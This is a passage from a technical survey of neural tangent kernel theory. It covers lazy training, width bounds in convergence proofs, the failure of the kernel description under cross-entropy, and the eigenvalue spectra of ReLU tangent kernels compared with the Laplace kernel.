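They measured the change in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained for 2^17 steps on 128 MNIST images. As the width m grew, the relative change in the first and last weight matrices fell like 1/√m, and the relative change in the matrices between them fell like 1/m. The change in the empirical tangent kernel was closer to 1/m than to their upper bound of 1/√m. The experiment shows the predicted trend over long training, though on a very small training set.

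Lee and colleagues also clarified how a trained network relates to Bayesian prediction. The initial function f_0 is a draw from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the NNGP kernel. If one trains only the last layer, the solution uses this kernel too, and the trained outputs are exact draws from the Bayesian posterior, which is the Gaussian process conditioned on the data. If one trains every layer, the initial function still has the NNGP covariance, but the solution uses the tangent kernel. The trained outputs are still normally distributed across random initialisations, but apart from special cases such as a linear network without biases, they are not draws from the posterior of any probabilistic model.

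The difference is easy to calculate for a two-layer ReLU network with one training example (x_1, y_1) and a new input x at cosine similarity 0.5 to x_1. Training only the last layer gives an average prediction of 0.609 y_1, and training both layers gives 0.942/2 = 0.471 times y_1. When both layers are trained, the bracket in the formula for f_∞ becomes f_0(x) − 0.471 f_0(x_1), whose variance is 1 + 0.471² − 2 × 0.471 × 0.609 = 0.648. Training only the last layer gives the posterior variance, 1 − 0.609² = 0.629, which is the smallest possible because 0.609 is the best multiple of f_0(x_1) for predicting f_0(x). In both cases the leftover initial function has a standard deviation of about 0.8, which is larger than the average prediction if y_1 is around 1.

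A paired initialisation removes this leftover. Take two copies of the network with separate weights θ and θ', give both the same random starting values, and train the combined function

F(x) = (f_θ(x) − f_θ'(x))/√2.

At the start the copies cancel, so F is zero at every input. The gradient of F consists of ∇f(x)/√2 for the weights θ and −∇f(x)/√2 for the weights θ'. The minus signs cancel in the inner product, so the tangent kernel of the combined network is Θ/2 + Θ/2 = Θ, the same as for a single copy. Training moves the two copies in opposite directions, so their difference grows to fit the data, and at infinite width F ends at Θ(x, X)K^(−1)y with no correction. The combined network has twice as many weights. Storing f_0 and subtracting it from the output has the same effect, and either method also removes any roughness the initial function would have added to the final prediction.

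### The first experiments

Jacot and colleagues compared the theory with finite ReLU networks, first on inputs from the unit circle. They plotted the empirical tangent kernel of networks with four weight layers against the angle between two inputs, using ten random initialisations at each of the widths 500 and 10,000. The average kernel was nearly the same at both widths, but individual kernels varied much more at width 500. They then trained the networks for 200 steps to approximate x_1x_2, the product of the two input coordinates. The narrower networks' kernels grew visibly during training, while the wider networks' kernels stayed almost fixed.

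In another test, the networks had to fit just four points on the circle. Because the initial function is random, the theory predicts that outputs at the remaining points are normally distributed. Jacot and colleagues trained ten networks of width 50 and ten of width 1,000 for 1,000 steps, and compared the resulting curves with the predicted 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The mean and spread looked close to the prediction even at width 50, but ten curves per width and four data points make this a rough check. The predicted percentiles also depended partly on simulation, since the team estimated the limiting kernels from a network of width 10,000.

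The third experiment tested how the error along a single component decays, using 512 MNIST digits. The three largest eigenvalues of the kernel were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to an almost constant function, so in theory an error shared by all the images shrinks by a factor of e in about 22 units of time. An error along the second component takes about 930 units to shrink by the same factor. To isolate the second component, Jacot and colleagues set the target to the network's own initial function plus half of that component. An infinitely wide network would then move to the target in a straight line, with a remaining error of 0.5 exp(−0.00108t). They trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The wider networks deviated less from the line, and their errors followed the predicted curve more closely.

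The narrower networks also reached the target sooner than the theory predicts. Jacot and colleagues suggested that this happened because the kernel grew during training, as they had seen on the circle. Multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect on training as multiplying the learning rate by that constant.

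## Lazy training and how wide is wide enough, 2018 to 2026

A very wide network with m neurons can fit its data even though each weight moves by only about 1/√m, or about 0.01 when m is 10,000. In the two-layer network f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j v_j φ(w_j·x), a shift of that size in one neuron's weights changes the output by about 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m. Gradient descent moves all the neurons to reduce the same errors, so these changes mostly add up, and the m neurons together change the output by about 1.

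### The linearisation error

The linear approximation f_lin that Lee and colleagues used leaves out the second-order effects of moving the weights. By Taylor's theorem, the error at weights θ satisfies

|f_θ(x) − f_lin(x)| ≤ ½ B ‖θ − θ_0‖².

Here B is the largest norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, at any point between θ_0 and θ. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. If each of m neurons moves by about 1/√m, the squared movements add up to about 1, so ‖θ − θ_0‖ stays of order 1 at every width. The approximation can therefore improve with width only if B shrinks.

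*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) works out B for a network with one input coordinate, considering only the incoming weights. Each incoming weight affects only its own neuron's term, so the Hessian is diagonal, with entries v_j φ''(w_j x)x²/√m. The norm of a diagonal matrix is the size of its largest entry, and the largest of m normally distributed v_j is only about √(2 log m), so B shrinks like √(log m)/√m. The gradient's entries also have size 1/√m, but its length combines all m of them and stays of order 1. A wide network's output therefore remains sensitive to its weights, but this sensitivity hardly changes as the weights move.

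This calculation needs a smooth activation. ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so proofs for ReLU instead count the neurons whose input changes sign during training.

### Output scale

A large output scale can also make a model nearly linear, and Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argued in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that scale matters more than width. If a smooth model starts with output zero and a large constant α multiplies its output, a tiny change in the weights is enough to reach the target, and almost any smooth model is close to linear over such a short distance.

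A model with a single weight shows the effect. The model is α(w² − 1), the weight starts at w = 1, and the target output is 1. For α = 1, the weight must reach √2, or 1.414, whereas the linear approximation 2α(w − 1) reaches the target at 1.5. For α = 100, the two weights are 1.004988 and 1.005000. The weight moves by about 1/(2α), and the gap between the two solutions is about 1/(8α²).

To find a general criterion, Chizat and colleagues compare two effects of one small gradient step. Let h(w) be the vector of a model's outputs, y* the vector of targets, and Dh and D²h the first and second derivatives of h with respect to the weights w. A step of size η on the squared error ½‖h − y*‖² reduces the loss by a fraction of about 2η‖Dh‖². The same step changes Dh by a fraction of at most about η‖h − y*‖·‖D²h‖. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially before Dh changes noticeably. Leaving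 out the factor 2, this happens when

‖h(w_0) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w_0)‖ / ‖Dh(w_0)‖² ≪ 1.

In the one-weight example, the left side is 1/(2α). The condition is sufficient but not necessary for lazy training.

Their theorems cover a scaled model αh with h(w_0) = 0, trained on a loss divided by α² so that training speed does not depend on α. Over any fixed training time, the weights move by O(1/α), meaning at most a constant times 1/α. The weights of the model and its linear approximation end up differing by O(1/α²), and their outputs by O(1/α). The constants can grow exponentially with training time for a general loss, but for squared error the bound on the difference in outputs grows only like K²/α, where K is roughly the number of gradient steps.

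Two further results cover unlimited training time for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola, as squared error does. If the model has enough weights to produce any small change in its training outputs, a large α guarantees that the training error falls exponentially to its minimum and that the outputs stay within O(1/α) of the linear model's throughout. With too few weights, lazy training still converges, but perhaps only to a local minimum, because a better solution may lie far from the starting point.

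Larger initial weights can have the same effect as a larger α. In a ReLU network with L weight layers and no biases, multiplying all the initial weights by 2 multiplies the output by 2^L. This makes the network lazier, provided the initial output stays bounded, as it does with the paired initialisation. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the learning rate also matters, and together with the initial scale and the width it determines whether an infinitely wide network trains lazily.

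### Two infinite-width limits

Width matters through its effect on scale. Chizat and colleagues consider a sum of m neurons with an output factor α(m), independent initial weights and neuron outputs that average to zero. The initial output then has size √m α(m), ‖Dh‖² has size m α(m)², and ‖D²h‖ is at most of order α(m). Putting these into the criterion gives the estimate

m^(−1/2) + (m α(m))^(−1).

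The first term comes from the random initial output and the second from the target. The second term has this size because moving every neuron a distance s in a helpful direction changes the output by about m α(m) s, so changing the output by 1 requires s of about 1/(m α(m)).

| Output factor α(m) | Size of the initial output | Movement per neuron that changes the output by 1 | Scale estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
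| m^(−1/2) | 1 | m^(−1/2) | m^(−1/2) |
| m^(−3/4) | m^(−1/4) | m^(−1/4) | m^(−1/4) |
| m^(−1) | m^(−1/2) | 1 | 1 |

With the usual factor 1/√m, the estimate goes to zero as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. With 1/m, the output is an average over neurons, so it changes by 1 only if typical neurons move by an amount that does not shrink with m. As m grows, training approaches the mean-field limit, in which a partial differential equation describes how the population of neurons moves. Infinite width therefore does not by itself imply a fixed kernel. In Chizat and colleagues' experiments, standard image classifiers lost much of their accuracy when a large α made them lazy.

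Researchers also disagree about how much hidden activations change when a lazy network trains. Earlier work concluded that they stop changing at infinite width. St-Arnaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, disputes this with a theoretical result for the last hidden layer. The answer depends partly on how change is measured. If each of m activations changes by 1/√m, each change vanishes as m grows, but the vector of all the activations still moves a distance of about 1.

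### The convergence proof

These results explain why a wide network is nearly linear, but not how wide it must be to fit a given dataset. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018) answered this for a two-layer ReLU network in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. They gave the outgoing weights random signs, kept them fixed, and trained the incoming weights on the loss ½ Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)². This loss omits the factor 1/n used by Jacot and colleagues, so training runs n times faster than in their equations.

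Let r be the vector of training errors and H(t) the empirical kernel matrix at time t. Then dr/dt = −H(t)r. Only the incoming weights are trained, so the kernel has only the incoming-weight term. At infinite width, its entry for x_i and x_j is x_i·x_j times the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. Du and colleagues prove that the smallest eigenvalue λ0 of this limiting matrix is positive whenever the inputs have unit length and no two are parallel.

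Suppose for now that the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) stays above λ0/2. Then

d‖r‖²/dt = −2rᵀH(t)r ≤ −λ0‖r‖²,

and so ‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ0 t)‖r(0)‖². The quantity rᵀHr is also the squared length of the loss gradient, a connection that *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) uses to explain fast convergence. While any error remains, the gradient cannot vanish, so this region contains no bad local minimum in which training could stop.

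An error that falls exponentially leaves the weights little time to move. Each neuron moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) ‖r(t)‖, and integrating this over all time gives a total distance of at most

2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (√m λ0).

The published lemma leaves out the factor 2, a slip that affects only constants.

It remains to show that H stays close to its initial value when the neurons move so little. H depends on the weights only through which neurons are active on which inputs. If a neuron moves by at most R, it can switch on or off for x_i only if w_j·x_i started within R of zero, which happens with probability at most about 0.8R. Summed over all n² entries, the possible changes move H by less than λ0/4 if R is a small enough multiple of δλ0/n², where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For large m, the smallest eigenvalue of H starts above 3λ0/4, so it stays above λ0/2, as assumed at the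 beginning.

The argument is a loop: the error falls because the kernel stays positive, the weights move little because the error falls, and the kernel stays positive because the weights move little. To avoid circular reasoning, consider the first moment at which some neuron has moved a distance R. Until then the kernel was well behaved, so the neuron can have travelled no farther than the distance bound above. If m is large enough to make that bound smaller than R, no such moment exists. Comparing the two distances gives a sufficient width of order n⁵‖r(0)‖²/(λ0⁴δ²). Since ‖r(0)‖² is of order n/δ or less with high probability, this becomes

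m of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³).

The result covers ReLU and unlimited training time, unlike the 2018 proof by Jacot and colleagues. Du and colleagues prove the same for ordinary gradient descent with steps of order λ0/n². Their analysis uses Li and Liang's observation that most neurons in a wide network never switch on or off for any training input during training. Li and Liang's convergence result needs a wider network to reach a smaller error, while Du and colleagues give a fixed width at which the error goes to zero.

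### From astronomical widths to smaller ones

For 1,000 examples, n⁶ is 10¹⁸, and a small λ0 makes the required width much larger. For two inputs with cosine similarity 0.5, the matrix in Du and colleagues' proof has λ0 = 1/3, so 1/λ0⁴ is 81. At cosine similarity 0.99, λ0 falls to 0.027 and 1/λ0⁴ rises to about 1.8 million. Adding examples never raises λ0, and how low it gets depends in part on the activation.

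Deep networks need more careful proofs, because a change in one layer affects all the layers above it. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, gave a proof for deep ReLU networks that also covers stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step. The width the proof requires is polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and the inverse of the smallest distance between two inputs. Du and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, gave a proof for smooth activations. According to Allen-Zhu and colleagues, its bound on the width grows exponentially with depth for fully connected networks, but not for residual networks, in which connections skip over layers. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU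 Networks*, proved a similar result for classification, again by showing that training stays in a small region around the initial weights.

Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, mention earlier polynomial width requirements as high as n^24. They reduced the required width by proving a larger lower bound on the gradient and a sharper bound on how far the weights move. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had not tried to optimise the exponents in their bounds, and they attributed most of the excess to worst-case handling of the kink in ReLU. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) lists results by Cao and Gu, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, and Ji and Telgarsky, which show how much the required width depends on the network and the loss.

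| Proof | Setting | Sufficient size, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | two-layer ReLU, squared error | m above n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³) |
| Cao and Gu | deep networks, stochastic gradient descent | m above n⁷ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | shallow networks | number of weights above n² |
| Ji and Telgarsky | two-layer ReLU, logistic loss | m above a power of log n |

For n examples, the condition of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi amounts to about n² weights. With 1,000 examples of 100 coordinates each, that is about one million weights, or 10,000 neurons with 100 incoming weights each. This is the square of the minimum, because a lazy network needs at least n weights to fit arbitrary outputs. Its kernel matrix is the product of an n-row matrix of gradients and its transpose, so it is singular if each gradient has fewer than n entries. Logistic loss, used for classification, allows a much smaller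 width, partly because the outputs need only the correct sign, not an exact value.

*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) improves one part of the argument. It includes a lemma showing that, for deep networks, a width of about n/λ1, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to keep the kernel eigenvalues away from zero at initialisation. Here λ1 is the smallest eigenvalue for the first layer. The lemma does not cover the later movement of the weights, and controlling that movement usually requires the greater width.

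*Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) improves the bound on that movement for physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy differential equations. The proof tracks the matrix of gradients J instead of the kernel matrix JJᵀ. The smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ is the square of the smallest singular value of J, so J can change by order √λ0 before the kernel could become singular. Bounding the change in JJᵀ directly would allow less movement. The resulting width is of order log(n)/λ0 or ‖r(0)‖²/λ0³, whichever is larger, with 1/λ0³ in place of the usual 1/λ0⁴.

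Analyses outside the lazy regime can relax the width condition further, but their guarantees are weaker. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) requires only one layer near the output to be wider than a fixed multiple of the number of examples. It proves that gradient descent gets close to a point where the gradient is zero, but that point might not be a global minimum.

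### A machine-checked proof

In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) used AI assistance to write a formal proof of a version of the whole loop in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. The proof covers two-layer networks with output factor 1/√m, fixed biases and a bounded activation whose slope is also bounded and changes at a limited rate, such as tanh. It uses the paired initialisation, with outgoing weights +1 and −1 in each pair of neurons, so r(0) = −y.

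The theorem assumes that the infinite-width kernel matrix has a smallest eigenvalue of at least λ0 > 0 and that the width meets explicit conditions. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, gradient flow has exactly one solution, and

‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² e^(−λ0 t/2)

at every time t. The exponent is half that of Du and colleagues because Zhu's conditions allow the smallest eigenvalue of the empirical kernel to fall as low as λ0/4. The assumption λ0 > 0 can fail. If every neuron started with zero incoming weights and zero bias, the tanh kernel would reduce to x·x', and its matrix would be singular for any dataset with more examples than input coordinates.

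The formal work exposed three weak points, one of which was the circular step in the loop. The version that Zhu submitted for review assumed the bound on each neuron's movement, and the later version derives it with the first-exit argument.

The bound on the linearisation error depends on how one measures distance between weights, which informal proofs often leave unspecified. If distance is the largest movement of any single neuron, a change of size 1 can move all m neurons by 1 together. Their second-order effects then add up to m × 1/√m = √m, so the error bound grows with width instead of shrinking. With Euclidean distance, the squared movements of the neurons in a change of size 1 sum to 1, and the Hessian norm is of order 1/√m. The linearisation result still holds, but only the Euclidean version of the argument proves it.

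The remaining problem was a loose estimate of how much the kernel matrix varies at initialisation. The usual estimate multiplies the number of neuron pairs by the largest possible contribution of one pair. Zhu replaced it with a known, sharper estimate based on the actual variance. For 32 examples with 16 coordinates each, this cut the width needed to bring the kernel within 0.3 of its limit from about 1.7 million neurons to between 14,000 and 18,000. These widths rely on numerical estimates of the variance, and Zhu has not yet built the improvement into the main theorem.

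It would not change the total much, because the condition on movement during training is far stricter. For tanh, inputs of length 1 and ‖y‖² = n, the required width under Zhu's definitions is about 450,000 n⁴/λ0⁴. With 16 examples in 8 dimensions and λ0 around 0.05, this is 10^15 to 10^16 neurons. The proof confirms the reasoning behind lazy training, but its width condition is not useful for networks that people train.

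### Why cross-entropy is harder

Everything so far depends on the network reaching its targets after a finite change in output. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, no finite output minimizes the loss. A network with output f assigns label 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so the loss on an example with that label is ln(1 + e^(−f)), which keeps falling toward zero as f grows but never reaches it.

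For a single training example and a fixed kernel value Θ, gradient flow gives df/dt = Θ/(1 + e^f). Starting from f = 0, the solution satisfies f + e^f = 1 + Θt. With Θ = 2, the output is about 7.6 at t = 1,000 and 14.5 at t = 1,000,000. The output grows logarithmically without bound, and the weights of a linear model must move in proportion to it.

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that training with cross-entropy loss eventually breaks the kernel description in fully connected and residual ReLU networks. At every finite width, the empirical kernel at some time differs from its limit on some pair of inputs by at least about λ0/(2n²), where λ0 is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix on the n training examples. This bound does not depend on width. The proof is by contradiction. If the kernel always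 stayed close to its limit, its smallest eigenvalue would remain positive and the outputs on all the training examples would go to infinity. In a finite network that requires unbounded weights, which would make the kernel unbounded.

The order of the limits matters because the kernel stays close to its initial value if the width grows while training time is fixed, but not if training continues forever at a fixed width. The theorem does not contradict earlier convergence results for classification, such as that of Zou and colleagues, because a network can reach any fixed positive loss after moving a finite distance. Yu and colleagues also trained a network of width 500 for 100,000 passes through the data to separate odd from even MNIST digits, and the kernel values at three selected points kept moving away from their initial values. They have not proved that the kernel goes to infinity or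 established how fast it changes.

Plenk and colleagues found two ways to restore lazy training for smooth activations. One is to add a penalty ½β‖θ − θ_0‖² to the loss, which pulls the weights back towards their initial values. Gradient flow never increases the total loss, so if the network starts with cross-entropy C_0, the penalty alone can never exceed C_0. This gives

‖θ_t − θ_0‖² ≤ 2C_0/β

for all time. The limit does not grow with width, while the Hessian norm shrinks like 1/√m up to logarithms, so the network stays close to its linear approximation even with ordinary labels. The trained function is then approximately the solution of a kernel problem, which minimises the cross-entropy plus ½β times the squared RKHS distance from the initial function.

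The other way needs no penalty, but every class must have a positive target probability, as in label smoothing, which lowers a target of 1 slightly. If the target probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the best output is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, instead of infinity. With more than two classes, adding the same constant to all the outputs doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so the guarantee applies to outputs after subtracting their mean, or to a network with one class's output fixed.

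In both cases, Plenk and colleagues bound the linearisation error by a constant times (log m)^c/√m, at all inputs and all times, where the constant c depends on the architecture. The result is about the kernel of the outputs before softmax converts them into probabilities. Liu and colleagues had shown in 2020 that the kernel changes during training if softmax counts as part of the network, so Plenk and colleagues treat softmax as part of the loss.

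The experiments repeated the odd-or-even MNIST task. With ordinary labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged. With label smoothing, it converged, but some distance from its initial value, because smoothed targets can still require a very wide network. With a penalty of β = 0.01, it stayed almost constant even at fairly small widths.

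## The function space of the ReLU tangent kernel, 2019 to 2021

An experiment with random labels gave an early hint about which functions the ReLU tangent kernel favours. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) had reported that image classifiers fit their training data perfectly even when random labels replace the true ones. Belkin, Ma and Mandal repeated the test with kernels in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (2018). The Laplace kernel needed about twice as many passes through the data to fit random labels as real ones, similar to the factor of about three for ReLU networks. The Gaussian kernel needed many more passes. After fitting their training data, the two kernels predicted new examples about equally well, even with added label noise. Belkin and colleagues conjectured that the type of non-smoothness in a kernel controls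 how easily gradient descent fits the data.

This is plausible because of how the kernels' eigenvalues decay. Random labels change arbitrarily between neighbouring inputs, so fitting them requires high frequencies. Gradient descent fits each frequency at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. On S^d, the Laplace kernel's eigenvalue at frequency l falls like l^(−(d+1)), while the Gaussian kernel's falls faster than any power of l. If wide ReLU networks resemble the Laplace kernel for this reason, their tangent kernel's eigenvalues should follow the same power law.

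### The two-layer kernel

In *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, Bietti and Mairal (2019) worked out the power law for two weight layers and no biases, where the kernel is Θ(u) = κ1(u) + uκ0(u), building on Francis Bach's earlier calculations for single neurons. For fixed weights w, the output φ(w·x) is a function on the sphere with some coefficient at each degree l. Averaging φ(w·x)φ(w·x') over random w gives a kernel whose eigenvalues are the squares of these coefficients, up to a constant. The step function, which gives κ0, has large coefficients at high degrees because it has a jump. ReLU, which gives κ1, has only a kink, so its coefficients are smaller by a factor of l. The nonzero eigenvalues fall like l^(−(d+1)) for κ0 and like l^(−(d+3)) for κ1.

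The factor u in uκ0(u) moves each degree to its neighbours. If η_l are the eigenvalues of κ0, then uκ0(u) has eigenvalue

[l η_(l−1) + (l + d − 1) η_(l+1)] / (2l + d − 1)

at degree l ≥ 1, which is a weighted average of the two adjacent values. The power law therefore stays at l^(−(d+1)). At high degrees this term, which comes from the incoming weights, is much larger than κ1.

Training both layers gives a larger function space, with rougher functions, than training the last layer alone. Bietti and Mairal show that an even function on S^d, meaning one with f(−x) = f(x), belongs to the tangent kernel's space if its derivatives up to order (d+1)/2 exist and are bounded. The corresponding condition for κ1 alone requires one more derivative.

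They also measured how quickly functions in the space can change. When k(x, x) = k(x', x'), an RKHS function with norm 1 can change by at most √(2k(x, x) − 2k(x, x')) between x and x', and some such function attains this bound. For two inputs a small distance δ apart, the bound is about δ with κ1 and √(2δ/π) with the tangent kernel. At δ = 0.01, that allows a change of about 0.01 with κ1 and 0.08 with the tangent kernel. No single limit on the slope holds for all norm-1 functions in the tangent kernel's space.

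### The missing odd frequencies

The bias-free two-layer kernel has a gap in its spectrum, because its eigenvalues are zero at every odd degree from 3 upwards. The cause is a simple identity:

max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2.

A ReLU neuron without a bias computes half the sum of w·x and |w·x|. The first term is linear, so it has degree 1. The second takes the same value at x and −x, so it contains only even degrees. A sum of such neurons therefore cannot contain any odd degree above 1, regardless of the weights or the number of neurons.

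Training the incoming weights does not help. The gradient with respect to w_j is proportional to x times a step function of w_j·x. The step function equals ½ plus half the sign of w_j·x, so the gradient is a linear function plus an even one. Written out, the tangent kernel is

Θ(u) = u + [2u arcsin u + √(1 − u²)]/π,

and everything after the first u is even.

In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) showed the practical effect on the circle. They fitted 51 points from cos(3θ) with a bias-free network of 2,000 hidden neurons, training only the outgoing weights. The network passed through all the points but interpolated badly between them, because it had to use even frequencies to match an odd function. An even function that equals cos(3θ) at a training point has the same value on the opposite side of the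 circle, where the correct value has the opposite sign. The same method fitted cos(4θ) well.

Bias-free networks trained on 1,001 points by gradient descent on the incoming weights failed to fit even the training data when the target had an odd frequency of 3 or more. A finite kernel matrix can still have positive eigenvalues for these frequencies, but they are so small that training makes almost no progress.

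Basri and colleagues solved the problem by adding a constant coordinate to every input, replacing x by (x, 1)/√2. The weight on the constant is a bias, which they start at zero. At the start, this bias does not change which neurons are active, but its gradient adds a multiple of κ0(u) to the kernel. Since κ0(u) = ½ + arcsin(u)/π, and arcsin is odd, the new term supplies the missing degrees. The eigenvalues on the circle, when only the hidden layer's weights and biases train, follow from their formulas:

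| Frequency l | Without biases | With biases starting at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.226 |
| 2 | 0.113 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.0077 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0041 |
| 6 | 0.0061 | 0.0031 |

The biases halve the eigenvalues at even frequencies because of the factor 1/√2 in the extended input. For large l, both even and odd eigenvalues approach 1/(π²l²).

### Eigenvalues from the endpoints

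These calculations rely on explicit formulas for one hidden layer, but the recursion makes such formulas unmanageable for deeper networks. Bietti and Bach avoided these formulas by showing that the power law depends only on the kernel's behaviour at u = 1 and u = −1, where the inputs are identical or opposite.

Take a kernel κ(u) on S^d that is infinitely differentiable for −1 < u < 1. Suppose that for small t ≥ 0

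κ(1 − t) = p(t) + c₊ t^a + smaller terms

κ(−1 + t) = q(t) + c₋ t^a + smaller terms,

where p and q are polynomials and a > 0 is not an integer. Then, for large l,

μ_l ≈ C (c₊ + c₋) l^(−(d+2a)) for even l

μ_l ≈ C (c₊ − c₋) l^(−(d+2a)) for odd l,

with a constant C that depends only on d and a. If the bracket is zero for one parity, the eigenvalues of that parity fall faster than this. If κ is infinitely differentiable up to and including both endpoints, all the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of l.

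The case of the circle explains the exponent. If two inputs are an angle θ apart, then t = 1 − cos θ, which is about θ²/2 for small θ. The term t^a therefore behaves like |θ|^(2a) near θ = 0, and its Fourier coefficients fall like l^(−(1+2a)). For a = ½, the term has a corner like that of a triangle wave, and its coefficients fall like 1/l². If a is a whole number, |θ|^(2a) is an even power of θ and is smooth at θ = 0, which is why the theorem excludes whole numbers.

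For general d, the eigenvalue is an integral of κ against a Legendre polynomial P_l:

μ_l = constant × ∫ κ(u) P_l(u) (1 − u²)^((d−2)/2) du, from −1 to 1.

The polynomial satisfies a differential equation in which l(l + d − 1)P_l equals a combination of its first two derivatives. Substituting this and integrating by parts twice moves the derivatives from P_l to κ. The result is an integral of the same kind, divided by l(l + d − 1), with κ replaced by

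−(1 − u²)κ''(u) + d u κ'(u).

Each round contributes a factor of about l^(−2) but turns t^a into t^(a−1) near the endpoints. The process has to stop once the boundary terms no longer vanish. The resulting upper bound is of order l^(−(d+2a)+2), which is too large by a factor of l².

Bietti and Bach remove this excess by subtracting simple functions with the same behaviour at the endpoints, namely (1 − u²)^a, which has only even degrees, and u(1 − u²)^a, which has only odd ones. By an exact formula with gamma functions, the nonzero eigenvalues of both fall like l^(−(d+2a)). Bietti and Bach subtract suitable multiples of these, together with similar functions for the next few terms, so that the leading exponent of the remainder is greater than a + 1. By the crude upper bound, the remainder's eigenvalues are then smaller than l^(−(d+2a)), so the subtracted functions determine the power law.

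The parity of the degree l matters because P_l(−u) = (−1)^l P_l(u). A singularity at u = −1 contributes with a plus sign at even degrees and a minus sign at odd ones, so it can reinforce or cancel the contribution from u = 1.

The proof differentiates κ repeatedly, but a small remainder can have large derivatives. For example, t² sin(1/t³) is much smaller than √t near zero, but its derivative contains the unbounded term −3t^(−2) cos(1/t³). An earlier version of the paper overlooked this. After David Holzmüller found the error, Bietti and Bach added the assumption that differentiating the expansions term by term gives valid expansions for the derivatives. The Laplace kernel satisfies this assumption because it has an exact series in powers of √t. For ReLU kernels, the assumption follows from how they extend to complex values of u.

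### The ReLU and Laplace spaces

With c = √2/π, the two arc-cosine kernels expand near u = 1 as

κ0(1 − t) = 1 − c t^(1/2) + …

κ1(1 − t) = 1 − t + (2c/3) t^(3/2) + ….

The square root in κ0 arises because a random neuron is active on exactly one of two inputs at angle θ with probability θ/π, and θ is about √(2t) for nearby inputs. κ1 is the integral of κ0, so its fractional exponent is higher by one.

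Near u = −1, κ0 has the fractional term +c t^(1/2) and κ1 has the fractional term (2c/3) t^(3/2). The endpoint theorem then gives the eigenvalues of all the kernels discussed so far. The following table lists the coefficients of t^(1/2) for the tangent kernels.

| Kernel | c₊ | c₋ | Even degrees | Odd degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer NTK, no biases | −c | −c | l^(−(d+1)) | zero from l = 3 |
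| Two-layer NTK, zero-initialised biases of scale β | −(1 + β²)c | −(1 − β²)c | l^(−(d+1)) | l^(−(d+1)) |
| Laplace kernel with bandwidth h | −√2/h | 0 | l^(−(d+1)) | l^(−(d+1)) |

In the biased network, the even eigenvalues are proportional to 2c and the odd ones to 2β²c, so at high degrees the odd eigenvalues are about β² times as large as the neighbouring even ones. Any positive β gives the same function space, but with β = 0.1 the network learns odd frequencies about a hundred times more slowly than neighbouring even ones. If the biases are instead initialised from a normal distribution, opposite inputs no longer send exactly opposite values into each neuron. The kernel is then smooth at u = −1, so c₋ is zero and even and odd degrees have the same constant.

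On the sphere, the Laplace kernel is exp(−√(2t)/h). Its expansion near t = 0 begins 1 − (√2/h) t^(1/2), with the same exponent, 1/2, as the ReLU tangent kernel's. If the network has biases, all the eigenvalues of its tangent kernel are positive and fall like l^(−(d+1)), as the Laplace kernel's do, so both kernels' function spaces are equivalent to H^((d+1)/2). Without biases, the two-layer network's space contains only sums of an even function in H^((d+1)/2) and a linear function.

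When only the last layer trains, the exponent is 3/2 instead of 1/2, and the even eigenvalues decay as l^(−(d+3)). Where both parities are present, the space is H^((d+3)/2), the same as for the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2.

Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, placed the Laplace kernel in a wider family, exp(−‖x − x'‖^γ/σ) with 0 < γ < 2. The fractional exponent is γ/2, so on the sphere the eigenvalues decay as l^(−(d+γ)) and the space is H^((d+γ)/2). The space grows as γ decreases, and for γ < 1 it is larger than the ReLU tangent kernel's.

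A finite network usually lies outside the function space of its limiting kernel. A single ReLU neuron has a crease where w·x = 0, and like the triangle wave it belongs to H^r only for r < 3/2. The tangent kernel's space on S² is H^(3/2), which excludes such a neuron, and the space is smoother on higher-dimensional spheres. Infinite width averages over so many creases that functions in the kernel's space no longer have them. Bietti and Mairal suggest that this mismatch may make finite networks more sensitive to adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes chosen to alter the output.

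### Three proofs of the Laplace equivalence

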